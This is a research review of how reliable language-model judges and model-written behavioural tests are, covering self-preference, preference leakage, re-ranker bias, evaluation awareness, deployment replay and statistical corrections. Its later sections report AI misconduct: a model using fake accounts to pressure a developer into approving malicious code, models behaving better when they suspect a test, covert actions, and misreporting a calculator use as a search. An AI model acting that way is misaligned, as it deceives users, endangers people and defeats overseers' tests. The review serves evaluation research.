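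Some effects are much larger than the average. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' wrong answers. The control also changes which models look biased. The table shows results for six sizes of Qwen 2.5 judging answers to open-ended requests.

| Size of judge | How often it chose its own worse answer | Difference from other models' worse answers |
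|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest models look the most biased in the middle column, but they were close to guessing. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them were in their own favour. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), similarly found that greater capability does not reduce self-preference and can make it worse.

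A strong model's bad answers may be more plausible than other models', in which case a vote for them is not favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacement answers that made the same mistake, and then only those from models of similar ability. The results were similar but less precise. The objection still has some force for the open-ended requests in the table, where "worse" can mean slightly worse or useless, and three other language models decided which answer was worse.

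Nearly all these judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models. Two other studies from 2026 looked for self-preference and found none when authorship was hidden from the judge. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), three models answered the same questions, and people and judges scored the answers. The researchers took each judge's scores relative to its average for the question, then subtracted the corresponding human scores to remove real differences in quality. They also subtracted the average for judges from other families to remove the effect of any quirk that all judges reward. Each family's remaining preference for its own answers was at most 0.035 standard deviations, well within chance.

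Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a selection task with no correct answer. Without labels, the judges scored their own selections slightly lower than others'. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. A developer can easily avoid this problem by removing model names from everything the judge reads.

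### When a model answers questions it wrote

A model may also have an advantage on a test that it wrote itself, even if a program does the scoring. Maheshwari and colleagues measured this with what they call the bias factor. A simple comparison of a model's scores on different tests won't do, because some models write easier tests than others. The researchers therefore began with how far the model scores above or below the average of all the models on each test:

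bias factor = (lead over the average on its own test) − (mean lead over the average on the other models' tests)

Suppose a model scores 80% on its own test, where the average is 70%, and typically scores 4 points above average on tests by other models. Its bias factor is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. A positive factor means the model does better on its own test than expected from its general ability.

The factors below are means over six tasks, recalculated from the individual results because the published averages for the two Llama models don't match them.

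| Model | Mean bias factor |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | +0.062 |
| GPT-4o | +0.033 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.020 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | +0.016 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.016 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.035 |

These figures give little support to Maheshwari and colleagues' conclusion that smaller models are biased towards their own data and larger ones are not. The smaller Mixtral model has a higher factor than the larger one, but more than half of its total comes from a single task, rating the similarity of tweets. GPT-4o has a higher factor than its smaller version, and both Llama models did slightly worse on their own tests. Each test had only 200 examples, so factors of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance. In SHELF, the synthetic library, Bommarito likewise found no consistent advantage for models from the family that wrote the documents.

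The factor was large on the flight enquiries, at 0.11 for GPT-4o and 0.14 for GPT-4o mini. One likely reason is that the model that wrote each enquiry also supplied its label. If the model confuses two of the 17 purposes, the answer key will contain that mistake. The model will then score points for repeating it, while models that answer correctly are marked wrong. Averaging over tests written by several models, as Maheshwari and colleagues recommend, reduces this advantage unless the other models make the same mistake.

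### Different models make the same mistakes

Shared mistakes can produce favouritism even when a judge doesn't favour its own style. A judge that accepts a false claim as true will accept it from any system, so systems that make the same false claims benefit most, even if they come from a different company. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which studies panels where no judge scores its own output, cites a 2025 finding that judges favour models that behave like them.

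On HealthBench, general-purpose judges often repeated a specialised grader's mistakes. In search, *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Fröbe and colleagues that language models agree with one another about relevance more than they agree with human assessors.

Shared errors limit how accurate a panel of judges can be. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no verdicts. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on about 10% of answers. If instead half of each judge's errors fall on answers that all three get wrong, the majority is wrong on about 13%, which is still better than one judge. A panel of 25 judges with independent errors would almost never be wrong, but adding more judges that share these errors could never bring the panel's error below 10%.

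The effect on unanimous verdicts is more serious, because developers may treat them as reliable. In this example, a unanimous verdict is wrong about 1.5% of the time if the judges' errors are independent and about 14% of the time if half are shared. A developer who sends only the split votes to an expert would miss the mistakes that all the judges make.

### Systems trained on the judge's writing

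Developers often use a strong model to write training examples for a smaller one, called the student. The student picks up some of the strong model's style and formatting along with its knowledge. If the strong model later grades the student, it may favour that style and formatting. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, named this problem and tested for it.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. A separate copy of each of two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, was then trained on each set of answers. Both students started from versions with no training in following instructions, which reduced the risk that they had already learned another model's style. The trained students answered questions from two public chatbot tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three models that had written the training answers compared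 their answers in pairs.

The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher judges than when the other student's teacher does. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges, but in only 40% when Gemini judges. Its average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher, an excess of 20%. Gemini's student has the same excess when Gemini judges, so the score, which is the average of the two excesses, is 20%.

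| Pair of teachers | Mistral student, Arena-Hard | Mistral student, AlpacaEval | Qwen student, Arena-Hard | Qwen student, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

If the two students were otherwise equal, a score of 37.1% would mean that each won about 69% of comparisons when its own teacher was the judge and 31% when the other teacher was. The choice of judge would then decide which student ranks first.

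The score can't show which judge is biased. In a head-to-head comparison, every win for one student is a loss for the other, so a gap between two judges' verdicts raises both halves of the score. The gap could come from two mildly biased judges or from one impartial judge and one very biased one. High scores appear only in pairs that include Gemini, which could mean Gemini was the main source of bias. It could also mean that GPT-4o and Llama favour similar writing, so neither judge's preferences gave its own student an advantage over the other's. The main experiment had no human verdicts to settle the question.

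Li and colleagues found that the bias grew with the share of the student's training data that came from the judge, and with how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the data. The two could be the same model, one could have learned from the other, or they could belong to the same family. The bias was strongest for the smallest students. The researchers suggest that small models mainly learn features that recur throughout the data, such as formatting. The bias was also stronger on subjective questions, where a judge has fewer criteria besides style.

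Preference leakage is harder to detect than self-preference because the judge never grades its own text. A developer can see that GPT-4o is grading GPT-4o, but most companies don't disclose their training data, so someone who compares two open models may not know that one of them was trained on the judge's output.

### Search engines that contain the judge

Many search engines retrieve results with a fast method, then use a language model to reorder, or re-rank, them. The re-ranker estimates how relevant each passage is to the query, which is also what a relevance judge does. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) compare using a language model to judge such a system to treating the top ten results of a keyword search as the only relevant documents. Keyword search would then get a perfect score, but the score would not be credible.

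Researchers at Google DeepMind tested for this bias in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*. They had several language models re-rank the top 100 passages from a keyword search for queries from TREC's 2019 and 2020 tracks. For comparison, they built an ideal ranking from the assessors' grades and made worse versions of it by swapping a few good and bad results. The table shows some of the nDCG scores for 2019.

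| Order of the results | Assessors' labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| Re-ranked by RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Re-ranked by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Ideal order with the best and worst results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Ideal order | 0.892 | 0.864 |

Both re-rankers scored below the ideal order and its mildly damaged version under the assessors' labels, but above the ideal order under Gemini's. The researchers call this a clear and substantial bias towards rankers built on language models.

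The comparison is also circular, which makes it less fair than it looks. The ideal order was built from the assessors' grades and then scored with the same grades. Any judge that disagrees with those assessors will give that order a lower score, even if its disagreements are random. A second group of human assessors would probably have scored it lower too, though perhaps not by enough to put it below the re-rankers.

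Comparing the re-rankers with each other avoids this problem. On the 2020 queries, two re-rankers built on older open models scored slightly higher than the one built on Gemini 1.5 Flash when the assessors' labels were used. All three of the larger Gemini judges ranked the Gemini re-ranker first. In both years, the difference between the Gemini re-ranker and one of the older ones was statistically significant with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, but not with the assessors' labels.

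The bias didn't extend to the wording of the passages. When Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote 4,000 of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the rewritten versions slightly lower, if anything. The judge seems to have favoured the re-rankers because they selected the passages it would have selected.

Meng and colleagues turned eight re-rankers from three families into judges and had each one score all eight, plus plain keyword search. Each judge tended to put its own re-ranker first and others from its family next. The smaller RankLLaMA model, for instance, ranked itself first and the larger one second, while the larger one did the reverse. Yet in roughly 40% to 50% of the comparisons, the judges agreed with TREC's assessors at least as well as UMBRELA did, so a check of agreement on ordinary systems would not have revealed the bias.

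### What happens when every system uses the judge

Clarke and Dietz simulated the extreme case with the 2024 TREC runs. They used UMBRELA's grades to reorder the results of every run, then scored the reordered runs once with the same grades and once with the assessors' labels.

| Systems compared | Kendall's tau, original runs | Kendall's tau, after re-ranking with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | about 0.85 | 0.63 |
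| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

Twelve systems had nDCG scores above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 under the assessors' labels. The scores under UMBRELA are high because re-ranking by its grades puts the retrieved passages in the best possible order according to those grades. A system can then lose points only for passages it failed to retrieve.

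Some of the fall in tau would have happened even with an unbiased judge. Re-ranking every run in the same way makes the runs more alike, and similar systems are harder to rank, particularly with only 27 queries. The figure for the top five also rests on ten pairs, seven of them in the wrong order, and a random ranking would do at least that badly about a quarter of the time. The inflated scores are much stronger evidence, because chance can't explain a gap of about 25 points in twelve systems.

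Re-ranking with UMBRELA also made the search engines better, consistently raising the runs' scores under the assessors' labels. In the real competition, Clarke's team re-ranked the track's baseline run with a similar method, and it moved from 9th to 4th place according to the assessors. A developer would be right to put such a model into a search engine, but couldn't then use it to measure the result, because any mistakes left after re-ranking are ones the model can't detect.

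### Tuning a system to the judge's scores

A system can overfit to a judge it doesn't contain if its developer keeps whatever changes raise the judge's score. Clarke and Dietz cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. They predict that machine and human labels will agree less than they do today as developers build such judges into their systems.

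This can happen even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts for its chatbot. The true quality of the resulting versions varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge's bias for or against particular versions varies with a standard deviation of 2 points. The version with the highest score will typically appear about 4 points better than average, but only about a fifth of that lead, less than 1 point, is real. Experts who could identify the best version would have chosen one nearly 2 points better than average. Testing each version on more questions wouldn't help, since the bias would stay the same.

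Developers can also exploit a proxy deliberately. To show this weakness, Clarke's team built the run that came 5th by machine labels and 28th by the assessors' labels. Broadly, the team combined results from many search methods and used a language model to choose among them.

A fixed judge also limits how much improvement a proxy can show. Dietz and colleagues quote a warning from Ian Soboroff of NIST that a model supplying the correct answers becomes the ceiling on performance. A system better than the judge will lose points where it is right and the judge is wrong, while a system that copies the judge's errors will not.

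### Which remedies work?

Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family of models for judging and keeping it out of every system under test. This prevents a judge from grading its own output, but they warn that overlapping training data may preserve the bias. The experiments above give some support to this warning. Gemini judges gave very high scores to re-rankers built on other models. In Meng and colleagues' tests, two families of re-rankers each rated itself best and the other second, and both rated a third family much lower. GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies but barely differed in their verdicts on each other's students, so replacing one with the other would not have revealed a bias they share.

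Dietz and colleagues consider a panel of judges more robust, provided that it excludes the vote of any judge related to the system being graded. This removes the most obvious favouritism but not the mistakes that all the judges share. It also requires knowing which models are related, which is often impossible when companies keep their training data secret.

Keeping the judge secret makes it harder to tune a system to its scores. Clarke and Dietz argue that competitors could still imitate the judge well enough, and their team's run supports this somewhat. The run used different instructions from UMBRELA's but the same underlying model, GPT-4o, and still came 5th. Hiding the model as well might work better, but they didn't test that. Secrecy doesn't reduce self-preference or preference leakage, since neither depends on anyone knowing which judge is used. Within a company, it is more practical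 to use one judge during development and an unrelated one for the final test.

Of these remedies, only fresh human labels can measure the bias as well as reduce it. They have to cover the outputs of the systems now under test, because labels on older systems can't reveal a bias towards a new one that contains the judge. The evaluator can then calculate how far the judge's score exceeds the experts' score for each system. If the excess is larger for systems related to the judge, the judge favours them.

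The number of labels needed depends on the size of the bias. A small sample would expose a 25-point inflation like the one in the re-ranking simulation, but a 5-point bias is much harder to detect. If the judge and the experts disagree on 15% of answers, the difference between the two systems' excesses has a standard error of about 4 points even with 200 labelled answers from each system.

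## Can model-written tests stand in for human judgement of how a model behaves?

AI companies also use language models to test other models for traits such as flattery, deception and power-seeking. These tests have no answer key, so the standard is a careful human reading of what the tested model did. Language models therefore replace both the person who would devise the situation and the person who would read the result.

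### Asking a model about itself

Perez and colleagues built 154 model-written tests in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). For the simplest ones, a language model wrote statements that someone with a certain trait would or wouldn't agree with, and another model filtered out those whose labels looked doubtful. The model being tested then answered whether it would say each statement. More complex items, such as sentences that test whether a model assumes a nurse is a woman, went through several rounds of writing and filtering.

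Crowdworkers rated the model-written test items as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels, sometimes a higher rate than for comparable human-written tests. The tests also gave an early sign that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them.

The high agreement concerns only whether the answers are labelled correctly. A crowdworker can confirm that "yes" is the power-seeking answer to a question about wanting more influence, but this doesn't show that a model which answers "yes" would seek power if it had the means, or that one which answers "no" wouldn't. Newer tools therefore put the model in a situation and observe what it does.

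### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025. A researcher writes a plain-language description of a situation to investigate. An auditor model then plans the test, plays the user, invents the results of any tools the model being tested tries to use, and adapts to that model's replies. A judge model scores the transcript on several traits. The first trial covered 14 models and 111 situations, and Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

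Petri is meant for exploring a model's behaviour broadly. To measure how often one particular behaviour occurs, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, built a companion tool with four stages:

1. A model reads a description of the behaviour, with example transcripts if there are any, and writes an account of what to look for.
2. It invents detailed scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
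3. It acts out each scenario with the target, playing the user and the tools.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and another model summarises the whole set.

The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. In one test, the target model has to pick the best of several research abstracts of similar quality, one of which is supposedly its own.

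To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. The Spearman correlation with the human scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the others were acceptable, but the researchers thought two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, were less suitable. Opus agreed with people best at the top and bottom of the scale, which matters most when the result depends on a threshold.

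With 40 transcripts, a rough 95% interval around 0.86 runs from about 0.7 to 0.9. The people who labelled the transcripts had also built the tool and refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of the two Claude models that did best, so outside readers might agree with the judge less.

Petri has been checked less thoroughly against human judgement. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a larger version with 181 situations, in which two auditor models from different companies test each target and three judge models from different companies score every transcript. This produces 1,086 scores per target, but the release reports no comparison between the judges and human readers. Using judges from several companies reduces the risk of self-preference, but it doesn't show that any of them scores a transcript as a person would.

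Both tools have since moved to an outside organisation, Meridian Labs. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations* describes the newest version of Petri, which lets researchers customise the auditor and the target separately and has an add-on called Dish that imitates real conditions of use.

### A correct reading of an unrealistic scene

A judge can agree perfectly with human readers about what happened in a transcript even when the transcript misrepresents the target. In Petri's first trial, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*, some models reported "misconduct" that was harmless, apparently because they were following the cues of a story about whistleblowing. Any reader would agree that these models blew the whistle, but it is much less clear what they would do in a real company.

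The result also depends on which model plays the user. Gupta and colleagues had four models play the user in the same scenarios, with the same judge. One set of scenarios tested a target secretly instructed to become more and more peppy. This target scored only about 1 point higher than an ordinary model when GPT-5 played the user, but about 6 points higher when the other three did. Checking the judge against human labels could not have revealed this, because the judge may have scored all the transcripts correctly.

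The ranking of models can also change with the test settings. The researchers ranked four Claude models by self-preference under different settings and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, but only 0.38 when they varied how much the testing model reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 nearly always ranked as the least biased, while the order of the other three changed.

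One way to test the whole procedure is to use it on models whose behaviour is already known. Gupta and colleagues gave models secret instructions to behave in ten odd ways, and Bloom clearly distinguished nine of them from the same models without the instructions. In the tenth case, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. This test provides better evidence than agreement on grading, because it covers the scenarios as well. But it was an easy test, because Bloom received the same description of the behaviour that the secret instructions used, and a model told to behave oddly is unlikely to hide it.

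Absolute scores from either tool mean little. Anthropic warns that Petri's scores depend on how many of the situations could plausibly bring out a behaviour, a number it calls largely arbitrary. If a model deceives users in 5% of Petri transcripts, we can't conclude that it deceives 5% of its real users.

### Models that notice the test

An unrealistic scenario is a bigger problem when the target can recognise it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of the cases examined. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence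 & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 tried to measure whether the model acted on the possibility that it was being tested, not just whether it considered it. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts met this standard, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The 43% figure comes from machine labelling, and the post objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

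Other evidence suggests that awareness of being tested often makes a model look better. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an experiment from an Anthropic system card, the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Researchers suppressed a pattern in a Claude model's internal activity that was linked to being tested. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more. Suppressing random patterns had much less effect, so the change probably didn't come just from interfering with the model. But suppressing other patterns linked to awareness also had little effect.

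*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported an improvement that is similarly hard to interpret. After training meant to reduce covert actions, OpenAI's o3 took them in 0.4% of tests, down from 13.0%. The share of tests in which o3 mentioned being evaluated also rose, from 2.3% to 4.5%, and the researchers think awareness of being tested probably explains part of the improvement. The 2.2-point rise in stated awareness could not by itself account for the 12.6-point fall in covert actions, but how much unstated awareness contributed is unknown.

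A model's belief that it is being tested can also accompany worse behaviour. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour on the grounds that the model thought the situation was fake.

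The greatest danger in comparing models is that some recognise tests more often than others. Suppose two models never misbehave when they recognise a test. Model A recognises half of the scenarios as tests and misbehaves in 10% of the rest, so its measured rate of misbehaviour is 5%. Model B recognises only a tenth and misbehaves in 7% of the rest, so its measured rate is 6.3%. A looks safer, although it would behave worse in real use. A judge whose error rates differ between systems creates the same problem, but here it can arise even if every transcript is graded correctly.

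XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests after the July incident, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they are more aware of being tested.

### Making invented scenarios more realistic

Petri 2.0 tried two remedies. The first was to rewrite the situations by hand, adding specific names and background and making the opportunities to misbehave less obvious. The second was to have a model check each of the auditor's messages before the target saw it and send implausible ones back for rewriting. Some clues that the situation was a test had to stay. For example, testing whether a model abuses unusual authority requires giving it that authority.

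On Claude models, the median relative reduction in stated awareness was 21.7% with the rewritten situations alone, 37.2% with the message check alone, and 47.3% with both. Even then, about half of the stated awareness remained, and Anthropic had no firm evidence about awareness that the models didn't state.

Misbehaviour rates stayed broadly similar for most models. This is only weak evidence that awareness had not distorted the earlier results much. If model A in the example above recognised 47% fewer of the tests, its score would rise from 5% to about 7.4%. With 362 transcripts per version, the number Petri 2.0 normally produces for each target, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

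One behaviour that did change was drastic action on a model's own initiative, which several models took less often in the more realistic versions. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the opportunity to act, which now came later and among mundane material. A lower score in a more realistic test can therefore mean that the test measures the behaviour less well.

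UK AISI has built an extension of Petri designed to resemble the work of a coding agent inside an AI company. Like Dish, it replaces a generic simulated setting with that of a specific job.

### Replaying real conversations

Another approach is to test a model on real conversations instead of invented scenarios. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. A grader model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same grader on its real conversations to see whether the predicted rates of misbehaviour were accurate.

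Separate copies of GPT-5.2 also measured the model's awareness in three ways: they guessed whether a conversation was a test, looked for reasoning about being tested for alignment, and looked for any reasoning about oversight.

| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning about an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
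| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a test of repairing software | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The classifier relied mostly on obvious features such as exam-style questions. SWE-Bench didn't look like ordinary use even though it contains real software problems, so authentic material alone isn't enough to make a test look like ordinary use. Replayed conversations were nearly indistinguishable from real ones by these measures.

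Replaying also predicted whether forbidden content would become more or less common between models better than OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of real prompts chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before. For kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. The usual tests did so in 7 of 13, which is about the level of chance.

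The predicted rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were closer to the real rates than an assumption of no change from the previous model in only 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially, they were closer in 8. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues mainly blame technical differences between the simulation and the live product.

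These checks compare machine labels with other machine labels. If the grader misses subtle deception in both the replayed and the real conversations, the forecast will look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates are both too low. Human readers would still have to grade a sample to detect this error.

Agents are harder to replay because they change files and contact other services. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding work. When the imitating model had no extra help, another model mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. When it had the original record, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to outside services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the other model could not tell the two apart.

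Outside researchers seldom have access to private conversations, so the study also made predictions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would misbehave less in about 64% of comparisons.

By December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed replaying alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. Replaying can't replace the invented scenarios, because it can't measure very rare behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) estimates the limit at once in 200,000 messages, and sabotage or an attack on a real person may well be rarer than that. For behaviour that rare, evaluators still need to invent the situation, and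 they have too few real cases to check whether the model would act the same way outside the test.

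## What can a small set of expert labels correct, and how much expert work does a proxy save?

When experts can grade at least some of a system's real outputs, a team can use their labels to correct the score from a language-model judge. The experts and the judge both label a calibration set, which shows how the judge errs, and the judge alone labels a much larger set. Two statistical methods combine the sets to estimate the score experts would have given if they had labelled everything. Any mistakes the experts make carry over into the corrected score.

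### Inverting the judge's error rates

The Rogan-Gladen estimator takes its name from the two researchers who published the disease-screening method in 1978. It solves the link between a judge's error rates and its reported score p for the true score t:

t = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

A team applies it in three steps:

1. Measure the judge's sensitivity (q1) and specificity (q0) on the calibration set.
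2. Have the judge label the larger set and note the share it accepts, p.
3. Put the three numbers into the formula.

Systems A and B from the earlier example are right 60% and 70% of the time, but a judge with q1 = 0.95 and q0 = 0.70 scores them at 0.69 and 0.755. The formula recovers both true scores, giving (0.69 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 0.60 for A and (0.755 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 0.70 for B.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated samples, if the team knows the judge's exact error rates. In practice the team estimates them from the calibration set, which leaves a small bias that fades as the set grows. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance:

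variance = [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − t)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + t²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

Here N is the number of answers that only the judge labelled, m0 and m1 are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the calibration set, and J is q0 + q1 − 1. Adding machine labels shrinks only the first term. A poor judge increases the variance because of the division by J², which multiplies it by 2.4 when J is 0.65 and by 25 when J is 0.2.

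### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's score without the two error rates. It calculates how far the judge's average exceeds the experts' on the calibration set, then subtracts that excess from the judge's score on the larger set. For A, the judge accepts 69% and the experts accept 60%, so the excess is 9 points and the corrected score is 0.69 − 0.09 = 0.60.

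This estimate is unbiased for a calibration set of any size and a judge of any quality, provided that the team draws the calibration answers at random from the answers it wants to score. Chen and colleagues give its variance, where n is the number of expert labels and d is the share of answers on which the judge and the experts disagree:

variance = p(1 − p)/N + [d − (p − t)²]/n

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

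estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on the larger set − judge's average on the calibration set)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The team picks the λ that minimises the variance, which is about 0.73 for A. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, so with a reasonably large calibration set, PPI++ is hardly ever worse than using the expert labels alone. The estimate is exactly unbiased only if λ doesn't depend on the same expert labels, but the bias from estimating λ is small in large samples.

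The formulas give these results for A with 200 expert labels on randomly chosen answers and unlimited machine labels:

| Method | Standard error | Expert labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | 3.5 points | 200 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 3.6 points | 180 |
| PPI | 2.7 points | 340 |
| PPI++ | 2.5 points | 380 |

The team would have done slightly better by ignoring the judge than by using Rogan-Gladen. Chen and colleagues proved that PPI always has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, if the calibration answers come from the same population as the rest.

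Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats using expert labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%. Even at 90%, the correction helps only for systems that are right between about 17% and 83% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier set of comparisons, even the small GPT-4.1 mini was good enough.

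### Borrowing error rates from another system

Rogan-Gladen is attractive because a team might measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new system. Ordinary PPI can't do this, because it corrects for the judge's average error, which depends on how often the system is right. The judge has the same error rates on A and B, but subtracting the 5.5 points by which it overrates B from A's 0.69 gives 0.635 instead of the correct 0.60. Rogan-Gladen with error rates measured on B gives exactly 0.60.

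Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason. In their simulation, the system was right half the time, while the share of right answers in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased, but PPI didn't. They assume that only the share of right answers changes, while the judge's chances of accepting a right answer and of rejecting a wrong one stay the same.

That assumption fails if A's wrong answers are unusually fluent and the judge's specificity on them is only 0.45. The judge then scores A at 0.79. Rogan-Gladen with the borrowed specificity of 0.70 adjusts this to (0.79 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 0.75, which is still above B's 0.70. The correction widens A's false lead from 3.5 points to more than 5. PPI with B's average error gives A 0.735, which is also wrong.

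Expert labels on A's own answers solve the problem. The specificity measured with them is 0.45, so Rogan-Gladen gives (0.79 − 0.55) / 0.40 = 0.60. PPI subtracts the average excess of 19 points from 0.79 and also gives 0.60. With PPI++ and 200 expert labels per system, B's lead of 10 points would be about 2.6 times its standard error, enough to rank the two systems with some confidence.

Fiedler calls the borrowing of error rates shared calibration, and shows that it magnifies any mismatch by 1/J. In the example, the judge accepts 10 points more of A's answers than the borrowed rates imply, which the correction turns into an error of 10 / 0.65, or about 15 points. Changing the estimator doesn't help, because to stay unbiased when only the share of right answers differs, PPI++ with borrowed labels would have to set λ to 1/J, which makes it the same as Rogan-Gladen.

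Fiedler also tried the corrections on the comparison of Gemma and Qwen, with Mistral Large as the judge. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 (−17 to −8) | −4.6 (−8 to −2) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 (−49 to −19) | −8.9 (−16 to −3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels for each model | −0.2 (−64 to +53) | −3.7 (−18 to +8) |
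| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 (+6 to +24) | −0.9 (−8 to +6) |

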